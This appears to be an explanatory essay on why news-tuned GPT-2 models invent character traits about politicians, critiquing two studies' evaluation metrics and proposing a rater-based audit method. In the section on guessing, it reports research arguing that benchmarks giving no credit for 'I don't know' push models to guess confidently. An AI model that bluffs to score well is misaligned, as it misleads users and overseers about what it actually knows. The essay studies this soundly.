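The printed outputs show signs of stock phrasing. The third outlet's model called one politician "a classic Party loyalist" and another "a classic leader". It described one as "a leader who is adept at top command" and another as "a leader who is adept at stoking passions". It described three more people as "a leader who" has a habit, may win a city's elections or may need to rein people in. A model that starts with the usual phrase for a politician and then completes it would be expected to produce this pattern. The pattern could also reflect the outlet's house style, and separating the two explanations would require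 a comparison with people the outlet never covered.

### Why a guess beats an admission

A model that imitates text well will make things up about people. Kalai and colleagues' result on facts that appear once explains why, and it sets a minimum error rate for birthdays. The result draws on Alan Turing's method of using things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose a naturalist has netted 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species she has caught. Turing's method gives the next butterfly about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

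The same reasoning applies to a training text. The share of birthdays that occur in it only once indicates how often a model will meet a question about a birthday it has never come across, and there it can only guess. In simplified form, the result is

error rate ≥ s − δ − small corrections

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, leaving out examples that say "I don't know". The other term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. If a model gives a group of statements a combined probability of 30% and they make up 30% of the text, δ is zero for that group.

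A model could escape the bound by having a large δ. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but its probabilities differ greatly from those of ordinary text. Training works against this because it reduces the loss, and Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss further. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the argument, which did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

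The bound therefore applies to models that imitate text closely. It doesn't make invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only a fixed list of questions, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never invent anything. The formula gives no number for traits, but models still face pressure to answer confidently.

Kalai and colleagues also argued that developers tune later models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When "I don't know" scores zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of earning a point is better. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model that is right with probability p will score p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering,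 which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9.

GPT-2 never went through tuning of this kind, so test scores can't explain the traits in the two direct studies, though they may help explain why newer assistants still describe people they have no information about. The 2023 study's scoring also had a similar gap. A sentence counted as a success only if it resembled something in the articles about that person, so a sentence stating that the outlet had reported nothing about someone's character would have had little chance of success.

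### Facts that are new to the model

News consists mostly of new facts, and fine-tuning a model on new facts can damage its existing abilities. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and a large set of short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

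The researchers first tested which answers the model could already give. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. Because the test questions were not in the training set, a simple failure to learn could not explain why a model got a question wrong that it used to get right.

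The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the models had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% on the whole test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had always answered correctly. A model trained only on facts that the original model knew this well barely changed.

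Across all the runs, a straight line described the relation well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the training set, and accuracy is in percentage points. Learning a known fact raised accuracy about as much as learning an unknown one lowered it.

They also trained a model on a set in which half the facts were unknown to it, replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know". When they stopped training early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Long training left that accuracy unchanged. A model trained on the real answers responded to every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with long training. This result suggests it would be worth training on sentences of the form "the paper has not described her character", which neither GPT-2 study included.

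Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model, on short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three newer models from the Qwen and Llama families, using equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when they left out the unknown facts.

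The two teams explain the damage differently. In the 2024 experiment, it spread to unrelated kinds of question, and a model that learned the locations of unfamiliar places got worse at saying who founded what. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to answer without any basis. If so, all new facts should do about equal harm. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some had plausible names, such as Bergadena, which joins parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The models learned both sets completely. Learning a million plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most four.

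They also made names of intermediate kinds by replacing parts of the plausible ones with code. With 10,000 new places, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and finally 10.3 for fully plausible names. Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways. To a first approximation, when it learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the effect on an older fact about Milan is

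change in score = learning rate × pull towards "Greece" × overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan

A code overlaps with hardly anything, so a model that learns one still places Milan in Italy. This is strong evidence against a general habit as the main cause, at least for places and countries. Kaplan and colleagues also cut the 15-point loss to about two points by penalising the model during training for moving away from its earlier predictions.

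Both explanations give reason for concern about a news-tuned model. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so any event from 2020 or 2021 in the 2023 study's articles was new to it, and the low losses show that Srivatsa and Srinivasa trained for a long time. If overlap is the cause, politicians are a bad case because they share titles, parties, surnames and set phrases. What a model learns about one may well carry over into its description of another, and this could happen even when every pronoun in the training text is right. Nobody has run this experiment with people in place of cities, or with traits in place of countries.

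Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response resembles the answers it saw in training for other unfamiliar questions, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts. In the 2023 study, the unfamiliar material in the second round consisted of sentences beginning "X is described as". If the same thing happened there, a model with no information about a politician's character would have used the kinds of endings those sentences had, which may explain the repeated "a leader who".

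### The luck of the draw

The software draws each word at random, so an unlucky word early on can constrain the rest of the sentence. Once the model has produced "an immature, perhaps", it has to continue the phrase, and it has done so with both "naive" and "anti-national".

Sampling a model many times will also bring out unlikely traits. A trait with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given output has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand outputs. Srivatsa and Srinivasa collected 7,347 different sentences about ten people from one outlet's model with a single prompt, so some of the odder descriptions may not be typical of what the model produces. A trait that appears in 300 of a thousand outputs is much better evidence of what the model learned, although the trait can still be wrong.

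Always taking the most probable word would remove the randomness, but every sentence would still contain a trait, and the output isn't reliably more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues asked their model what work Scott McGrew, a journalist, does. The most probable answers included film director and actor, both false, and "journalist" appeared only among the random samples. They found the same pattern for 17% of the facts they tested. Kalai and colleagues list randomness among the causes of error that earlier researchers have proposed, but neither GPT-2 study compared random with most-probable output for the same person and prompt. That comparison would take little computing and would show how many of the invented traits come from random sampling alone.

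## What the two direct studies found

Neither GPT-2 study counted invented traits. In 2022 the team asked people whether each description was relevant to the politician. In 2023 Srivatsa and Srinivasa used a program to search for similar sentences in the outlet's text. Both studies report figures that a reader could easily mistake for a rate of invention.

### What people made of 5,600 outputs

For *Zero-shot Entity and Tweet Characterization with Designed Conditional Prompts and Contexts*, one evaluator for each of the seven outlets read the 800 outputs of that outlet's model. The evaluator answered two questions about each output. The first was whether it was relevant to the person and factually correct, and the second was whether it described a characteristic of the person.

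| Evaluators' verdict | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not both relevant and correct | 3,585 | 64.02% |
| Relevant and correct, but no characteristic | 528 | 9.43% |
| Relevant and correct, with a characteristic | 1,487 | 26.55% |

For Ada Venn, the imaginary mayor, "is known as the mayor of the city" would belong in the second row and "is a very decisive leader" in the third.

The 64% is not a rate of invention, because the first question combines several tests. An evaluator might have answered no because a sentence was about another subject, made little sense, or was clear but false about the politician. The team had already discarded 1,334 outputs that were not clear English, but it left the rest unedited, so some fragments probably remained. The published counts don't separate false statements about the politician from fragments and off-topic sentences, which are not inventions about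 the politician.

The 1,487 outputs that passed both questions could also include invented traits. The team considered also asking whether the characteristic was correct, but worried that evaluators' opinions of a politician would bias their answers. It concluded that only a domain expert should judge this, and no expert did. The team also doesn't describe evaluators checking outputs against the articles. An evaluator who already thought of Venn as decisive would pass "is a very decisive leader" even if the newspaper had never portrayed her that way. The share of invented traits could therefore be well above or well below 64%.

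Only one person evaluated each outlet's outputs, which adds another uncertainty: a strict evaluator would have affected the results in the same way as a poor model.

The team compares its total share of relevant outputs, 35.98%, with an unsourced "50% benchmark for GPT-2". The benchmark probably comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, where the company wrote that on familiar topics such as Brexit the model seemed to produce "reasonable samples about 50% of the time". That was an informal remark about a model more than four times as large, so a lower score means little. The team also expected its score to improve over more experiments. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but there is no reason to expect a higher score. Counting the discarded outputs as failures would lower the score to 29%.

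The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the overall rate, because the same seven people judged every prompt. "Is a very" did best, with 55.4% of its outputs relevant and 45.3% both relevant and characterising. "Is called the" did worst, with 24.6% relevant and 15.7% both. For each of the other six prompts, between 29% and 43% of outputs were relevant.

Some of this gap may be due to vagueness rather than accuracy. The natural way to complete "is called the" is with a title or nickname, and an evaluator can recognise a wrong one. But almost any adjective can follow "is a very", and few evaluators would call it factually incorrect to say that a prominent politician is very popular.

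The team also had a program sort the outputs into four groups by their sentence vectors. In one group, 57% of the outputs contained no adjective, and the evaluators had rejected 75% of them as not relevant. The team treats this as its main finding from the grouping. Adjectives explain only part of the difference, because in two other groups only 22% of outputs lacked an adjective, yet the evaluators had rejected 47% of one and 68% of the other.

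The team ran the same prompts through GPT-2 without fine-tuning and found the results incoherent and random. It published no count, so the news experiment can't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

### The tweet experiment

A smaller experiment in the 2022 study did include that comparison. The team fine-tuned a larger GPT-2 (774 million parameters) on three collections of tweets about public controversies, then prompted each resulting model and the unmodified one about four politicians. It kept the four outputs with the most adjectives out of every ten, which left 128 per model. Two experts judged whether each output was relevant to the person and characterised them.

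| Training text | Tweets | Characterising outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | 1,076,795 | 47.65% |
| Farmers' movement | 56,271 | 60.15% |
| Abuse of economically weaker groups | 88,416 | 72.65% |
| None (unmodified GPT-2) | 0 | 49.21% |

The model trained on by far the largest collection did slightly worse than the model with no fine-tuning (61 outputs against 63). The best model's lead over the model with no fine-tuning (93 against 63) is too large to put down to chance, but the lead of the model trained on farmers' tweets (77 against 63) might well be chance.

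These judgments are more trustworthy than those in the news experiment because the two experts agreed well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the team chose the outputs because of the adjectives they contained, so these percentages can't be compared with the 26.55% from the news models. The experts also weren't asked whether the traits were right.

### A program's judgment in 2023

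Srivatsa and Srinivasa report no human scoring of their models' sentences. A sentence passed if its closest match in the outlet's text scored at least 0.6 and was about the same person. They searched for matches twice, once in the outlet's articles and once in the rewritten "is described as" sentences.

The published tables don't give the share of sentences that passed, but it is possible to work it out. The first outlet's model produced 3,010 distinct sentences from the prompt ending in "having characteristics". In the search of the articles, 41% of them had a close match, meaning one that scored 0.6 or more. The precision, which is the share of close matches that concerned the right person, was 0.888. So

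close matches = 0.41 × 3,010 ≈ 1,234

close matches about the right person = 0.888 × 1,234 ≈ 1,096

About 36% of the sentences therefore passed and 64% failed. The match with the 64% in the 2022 study is a coincidence, because people judged relevance in one test and a program measured resemblance in the other.

The rest can be calculated from the published recall, 0.842. Recall is the number of passes divided by the number of sentences whose closest match was about the right person, whatever that match's score.

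| Closest article sentence | About the same person | About someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.6 or more | 1,096 (36%), "true positives" | 138 (5%), "false positives" |
| Scores below 0.6 | 206 (7%), "false negatives" | 1,570 (52%), "true negatives" |

In most studies, recall is the share of relevant items that a system found. Here the calculation starts from the model's sentences and never counts the traits in the articles, so recall doesn't show how much of the outlet's portrayal of a politician the model reproduced.

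This calculation is correct only if the column that Srivatsa and Srinivasa head "% of Distinct Semantic Matches" gives a share of the generated sentences. They say they computed precision and recall from the number of distinct generated sentences, which supports that reading. But they also say that more than one generated sentence can be similar to the same sentence in the outlet's text, so the column may instead count distinct sentences from the outlet's text. If it does, the calculation is wrong and the real pass rate is probably higher.

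F1, a score that combines precision and recall, still sets an upper limit under either reading. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines it as their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low whenever either of the two is low. In terms of the four counts,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The total number of sentences is at least the sum of the three counts in this formula, so the pass rate is at most F1 / (2 − F1). The first outlet's row has an F1 of 0.864, so its pass rate is at most 76%.

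The same calculation works for the other outlets and for the prompt ending in "being", the other prompt that reliably calls for a trait. If the assumption holds, between 21% and 43% of the sentences passed.

| Outlet | Prompt ending | Sentences | Close match | Precision | Passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | having characteristics | 3,010 | 41% | 0.888 | 36% | 0.864 |
| 1 | being | 7,347 | 50% | 0.852 | 43% | 0.898 |
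| 2 | having characteristics | 4,407 | 27% | 0.892 | 24% | 0.910 |
| 2 | being | 4,985 | 51% | 0.837 | 43% | 0.894 |
| 3 | having characteristics | 5,418 | 22% | 0.945 | 21% | 0.953 |
| 3 | being | 9,591 | 47% | 0.889 | 42% | 0.921 |
| 4 | having characteristics | 177 | 42% | 0.679 | 29% | 0.789 |
| 4 | being | 5,375 | 48% | 0.874 | 42% | 0.903 |

The two remaining prompts are less direct requests for a trait. By the same calculation, 45% to 49% of the sentences passed for "stating" and 12% to 29% for "performing". "Stating" had a higher pass rate than either trait prompt at every outlet, perhaps because news articles often report what politicians said.

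### How a low match rate can go with a high F1

The third outlet has the highest F1 in the table, 0.953, but also the lowest pass rate. Of its 5,418 sentences, about 1,126 passed, 66 closely matched a sentence about someone else, and 47 weakly matched a sentence about the right person. The other 4,179, or 77%, only weakly matched a sentence about someone else. These count as true negatives, which are not part of the F1 formula, so another 10,000 of them would not have changed the score.

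Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that true negatives can grow from none to nearly all cases without changing precision, recall or F1. This makes sense for search engines, for which researchers adopted F1, because nobody cares how many irrelevant pages a search left out. In the 2023 study, however, the true negatives are sentences that a model wrote about a real person.

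Using another measure would not solve the problem. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* describes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts and is often a better choice when one kind of case is much more common than the other. For the third outlet's row, the coefficient is about 0.94, nearly the same as F1, because it counts the 4,179 true negatives as correct decisions.

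The labels are the problem because they were designed for programs that make a yes-or-no decision about each case, such as whether an email is spam. The only such decision in the 2023 test is whether a similarity score reaches 0.6, and the test checks that decision against whether the closest sentence is about the same person. A high F1 therefore means that a score of 0.6 or more is a good sign that the two sentences are about the same person, not that most of what the model wrote resembled the outlet's coverage.

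Names may make that sign look better than it is, because Srivatsa and Srinivasa left them in place when they searched the articles. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) tested programs that turn sentences into vectors and found that similarity depends more on whether two sentences mention the same participants than on whether they have the same predicate. "Ada Venn is a bully" could therefore score fairly well against an article sentence that is only about Ada Venn opening a library.

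Srivatsa and Srinivasa masked the names for the search of the rewritten sentences. Precision fell in seven of the eight rows, dropping from 0.888 to 0.504 in the first outlet's "having characteristics" row. The exception was the fourth outlet's "having characteristics" row, which has only 177 sentences. The two searches also used different texts, so masking may not explain the whole drop. By the same calculation as before, between 11% and 31% of sentences passed.

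### Passing is not the same as support

A sentence can pass without the articles supporting it, as the claim about house arrest and the insult to politician B did.

Srivatsa and Srinivasa define a success as a "novel" characterisation, but their rule sets no upper limit on the similarity score, so near-copies also pass. For example, one model generated the claim that a politician was visiting a state for two days, which is nearly identical to the matching article sentence. The claim is supported, but it is neither novel nor a trait.

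Research on newer models gives more reason to doubt similarity as a test. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other subjects. They used a separate model to check whether each answer contained a specific true fact that the question hadn't given away. Answers with such a fact had an average similarity of 0.88 to a reference text about the subject, and answers without one averaged 0.80. The two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. A made-up biography of a computer scientist, for example, resembles a real one because both discuss the same field. The study measured similarity with a different program, so its averages can't be compared directly with the 0.6 cutoff.

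*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) set cutoffs that caught about 95% of models' errors and counted how many sound answers they also flagged. In a set of ChatGPT answers, they flagged every sound answer, whether the cutoff used similarity alone or combined it with two related scores. In biographies written by GPT-3, an older model, the combined score flagged half of the sound ones. Sinha attributes this to GPT-3's cruder errors, such as invented awards, which moved the text further from its source. GPT-2 is older still, so a similarity score might catch some of its wilder inventions. But the cutoff in the 2023 study was not checked against human judgments, so there is no way to know how many it caught.

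A sentence can also fail even though the articles support it. A newspaper might show that Venn is decisive through a dozen reports of quick decisions, none of which resembles the sentence "Ada Venn is described as being decisive". Srivatsa and Srinivasa also left out article sentences with a length of ten or less, presumably counted in words, because they wanted sentences with enough information. That would exclude "Ada Venn is decisive", even though it states the trait directly. So the split in the first outlet's row, where 36% passed and 64% didn't, doesn't show how many traits were supported and how many were invented.

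### What the results offer someone studying outlets

Srivatsa and Srinivasa call their results encouraging. Part of their evidence supports that view for the study of outlets, which can tolerate some inaccurate sentences. With the names masked, about half of the close matches in most rows still concerned the right person, so the models evidently learned something about which descriptions fit which people. The rewritten sentences covered 69 to 140 people per outlet, and the share would probably have been much lower if the models had assigned descriptions at random.

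They also compared the sentiment of each sentence that passed with that of its match. For the two trait prompts, the average difference in the article search was between 0.024 and 0.177, which they consider marginal. But they don't give the scale, and the comparison leaves out every sentence that failed.

Their most striking evidence is that models trained on different outlets described the same politician differently, for example as "an immature, perhaps anti-national, protestor" and as "a true patriot". The examples they chose all had similarity scores above 0.75 with the outlet's articles, well over the pass mark. But the examples from the fourth outlet's model came from the prompt ending in "being", while those from the other three came from the prompt ending in "having characteristics", so the prompt may explain part of the contrast with the fourth outlet.

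The sentiment counts in the 2022 study allow a fairer comparison because every model got the same prompts, and the small differences between outlets could be due to chance. The gap between the most and least positive outlets' models for each person averaged just under eight percentage points, about what seven identical models would show with so few outputs. The team noted that three outlets' models were more positive about three people from the same party, but their average lead over the other four outlets' models was only about two points. Counting positive and negative outputs is crude, however, and could miss real differences in how outlets portray someone.

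The differences between people were clearer. Two of the ten had the lowest positive shares at all seven outlets, allowing for ties. They averaged about 82%, compared with about 91% for several of the others.

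## How to make a sound count of invented traits

A research team with the models and articles from the GPT-2 studies could count the traits the models invented. The procedure below adapts methods from research on fact-checking machine-written text to account for how traits differ from ordinary facts. It relies mostly on people because automatic checks do badly on descriptive words.

### Choosing the articles, people and prompts

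The team first settles on the reference text. It should contain every article used in fine-tuning, with its date and in its original form, because processing may have replaced pronouns with the wrong names.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method for scoring machine-written biographies. They argue that a checker should assess whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. The result depends heavily on the source. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points.

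*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with its training data, so an answer that repeats a mistake in that data is not a hallucination. A news-tuned model is trained on two sets of data, first web pages and then the outlet's articles. A trait found only in the web pages still counts as invented, because the aim is to learn whether the description reflects the outlet's reporting.

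FActScore also assumes that the source does not contradict itself, which is unrealistic for several years of news. A newspaper may call Ada Venn, the imaginary mayor, popular in 2016 and isolated in 2021. The simplest rule is to accept support from any year and record the date of the supporting passage, so that readers can see how much of the model's description is out of date.

The sample should include people with a lot of press coverage and people with little. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people and 16% of its claims about the most obscure. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten bands by prominence and drew 500 from each. A team working with one newspaper could count the sentences about each person, then draw half its sample from people with more than 500 sentences and half from people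 with fewer than 20. It should report the two halves separately, since a combined average depends on how many people it drew from each.

Adding a few made-up politicians also helps. Every trait the model gives them is an invention, so these outputs show which phrases it uses when it has no information about a person. Bang and colleagues did something similar with nonexistent animals and products.

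The team uses the same prompts for every public figure in the sample and keeps every output, including repeats and broken sentences. The prompts should allow the answer "not reported". GPT-2 would need examples of that answer in its fine-tuning text, because it doesn't follow instructions.

The team must count "not reported" answers separately. In one of the tests by Amatya and colleagues, a training method raised a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its accuracy on all the questions stayed at about 3%. The model had mostly declined more often. A sound count therefore includes both the share of invented traits among the descriptions the model wrote and how often it wrote none. A "not reported" answer is also wrong if the newspaper did describe the person.

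### Splitting and labelling

A sentence can contain several traits, so the next step is to split it. For example, "Venn is a decisive former nurse who speaks Portuguese" becomes three claims. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Splitting text too finely produces claims that are easy to support, which make the share of invented traits look smaller. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people compare their method with an earlier one called SAFE, which had turned a remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California also contains the claim that California exists. For this count, one claim per trait is enough.

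Each claim should keep words such as "may" and "her rival said". According to *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore-style splitting often weakens them, so its own method keeps reporting verbs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a source describes a man named Miller as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If a program shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a checker could confirm it with an article about another Miller who designs buildings.

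The team should finalize the list of claims before anyone labels them. Amatya and colleagues ran an extraction program twice on the same texts, and it produced identical lists less than half the time.

Next, someone searches the articles for the person's full name, surname and any offices held, reading far enough past each match to catch passages that use only pronouns. For each trait, they look for the word itself, its synonyms and acts that would imply it, such as quick decisions for "decisive". An incomplete search can make a supported trait look invented, so a second person should repeat the search before the team labels a trait invented.

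The raters then label each claim as supported, distorted, invented or, if they cannot judge it, uncheckable. "Venn is a leader of her kind" is too vague to judge, but they can judge "Venn is arrogant" because they only have to decide whether the articles portray her that way.

Raters can often agree on whether a loosely defined word is misused. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, had three people mark errors in machine-written basketball reports. The reports often misused "led", which could refer to points, rebounds or several other things. The three people sometimes disagreed about the word, but they all agreed on most of the uses marked as wrong.

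Whether a claim is labeled uncheckable can also depend on how far raters search. In that project, Thomson and Reiter told their raters to look at no more than four earlier games, which made a player's season average impossible to check. A team that limits searching should publish the limit.

Copied opinions also need a rule. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search engine that writes answers. Five were subjective, often because the program had copied an opinion, such as a *Guardian* writer's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, without attribution. A trait copied in this way counts as distorted.

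Finally, the team checks each checkable claim against the public record and notes in a separate column whether it is true, false or unknown.

### Two raters who cannot see the outlet

Two people should label every claim without seeing each other's labels or the name of the outlet, because names can affect how people label a text. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten people 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with party names attached at random. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) report in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* that naming the Greens made people 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive about immigration, compared with giving no party name. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label more likely, while the two centrist parties' names had no clear effect.

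Traits probably leave even more room for raters' own views to affect their judgments. A rater who dislikes Venn may think that closing the bridge clearly implies she is reckless, while a supporter may accept "bold" and call "reckless" an invention. Raters can also disagree about whether the coverage is biased. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study in which Republicans often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw it as neutral.

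Replacing the names of people and parties with letters, in both the claims and the passages, removes some of the bias, but raters can still recognize some people by their office or a scandal. Two raters with the same prejudice can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong, so the two raters should have different politics, and the team should compare their labels separately for each party's politicians.

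The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose they label 100 traits:

| | Rater B: invented | Rater B: not invented |
|---|---|---|
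| Rater A: invented | 20 | 10 |
| Rater A: not invented | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 traits, so pₒ is 0.80. Each calls 30% of the traits invented, so by chance both would say "invented" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and "not invented" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That makes pₑ 0.58, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. With four labels, pₑ is the sum of four such products.

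Raw agreement can be misleading when inventions are rare. If two raters each call five of 100 traits invented, but never the same ones, they still agree on 90% of the traits. Kappa is then about −0.05, which shows that their labels are useless for finding inventions.

The two raters in the audit by Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of claims, with a kappa of 0.50. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reached 88% and 0.73 when they double-checked errors in summaries. Agreeing on loaded words may be harder. Three experienced researchers marked biased words in news statements for *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), and their agreement was only 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of raters.

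Practice helps annotators agree. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people decide which sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the real task, after they had discussed their disagreements. A team counting traits could practise in the same way on descriptions outside its sample.

A third rater can settle the remaining disagreements, but the published results should still include the original labels. In the example above, the two raters agreed that 20 traits were invented, and at least one of them called 40 invented. Readers given only a single figure of 30% would not see that range.

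### How many descriptions to collect

Suppose the team collects ten descriptions of each of 40 people, and 30% of the 400 contain an invented trait. If the descriptions were independent of each other, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 1.96 × 0.0229 ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points either way.

But ten descriptions of the same person are not independent. If the newspaper never described someone's character, most of that person's descriptions may contain an invention. Statisticians express this as a correlation, which is 0 if descriptions of one person are no more alike in this respect than descriptions of different people, and 1 if a person's descriptions all contain inventions or all do not. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of

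1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The margin of error grows by a factor of about 1.67, the square root of 2.8, from 4.5 to 7.5 points. The 400 descriptions then give only as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22.5% to 37.5%.

| People | Descriptions of each | Total | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 7.0 |
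| 80 | 5 | 400 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 4.5 |

Adding people improves the estimate a lot, but doubling the number of descriptions per person has little effect. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so a team should estimate the real value from a small pilot.

Comparing people with high and low coverage takes a larger sample. With 20 people in each half and rates near 30%, the margin is about 10.6 percentage points on each half and about 15 on the difference. This sample is large enough to detect a drop as steep as the one Min and colleagues found, but not a modest one.

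These margins account only for sampling error, not for disagreement between raters, which ranged from 20% to 40% in the example with 100 traits.

Cost also limits how many descriptions can be checked. Thomson and Reiter paid about $30 to have three people check one 300-word basketball report, which took each of them 20 to 30 minutes. A one-sentence description is much shorter, but checking it means searching a newspaper's archive, which takes longer than looking up a score.

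### What automatic checks miss

People can realistically check 400 descriptions by hand but not 40,000, so researchers have built programs to do the checking. Similarity scores are the weakest option because two sentences can score high even if they share little more than a subject.

An entailment model is a program trained to classify whether one text implies another. Metropolitansky and Larson used one to check whether each of 80 claims followed from its source sentence. The model's results differed from their own judgments on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another. A large language model with a suitable prompt differed on only five. Traits would be harder to check, because the evidence for one may be spread over many articles.

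FActScore splits a text into claims and calculates

score = supported claims / all claims

Min and colleagues built an automatic version that estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. That is good enough for ranking models, but individual verdicts may be wrong more often, since wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in the overall score. The method also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates that assumption. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain few debatable statements. Character traits are often debatable, so a list of them is close to the opposite of what the method was designed for.

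VeriScore, a method by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. Its best openly available checking model reached an F1 of 0.84 against human labels. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore matched the raters' consensus on 84% of 300 claims, with a kappa of 0.65. Where the two raters agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

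Counting every rejected claim as an invention can overstate the number of inventions. Suppose a program with those accuracy rates accepts 60 claims out of 100 and rejects 40. About 2 of the accepted claims are unsupported, and about 14 of the rejected ones are supported. The true number of unsupported claims is then about 28, not 40, and some of those are distortions rather than inventions.

According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a later method called FaStFact reads longer stretches of documents, because short search snippets can leave out what a checker needs. It also saves money by skipping some searches when it is confident about a claim. Skipping them could be a mistake here, because a trait can be common knowledge about a politician without appearing in the newspaper.

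Other programs check single words and phrases. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with a label for each of 18,785 words and phrases. About 29% of the adjectives were hallucinated, nearly as high a share as for proper nouns. The researchers tested five methods that use uncertainty in a language model's word probabilities to detect hallucinations, without consulting any source. With one model, the best method found 66% of the hallucinated items, but only 38% of the items it flagged were hallucinated.

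Such methods would probably do worse on the 2023 GPT-2 models. Those models were trained until they typically gave the next token a probability above 90%, so they might give an invented trait as high a probability as a supported one.

The remaining option is to give a large language model the source and ask it to list the errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models on about 1,265 summaries, and the best reached an F1 of 0.67. The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements. It had apparently accepted the originals because they matched its existing knowledge. A model used this way may accept "combative" for a famous politician on reputation alone, and so miss the inventions that a study of the outlet needs to find.

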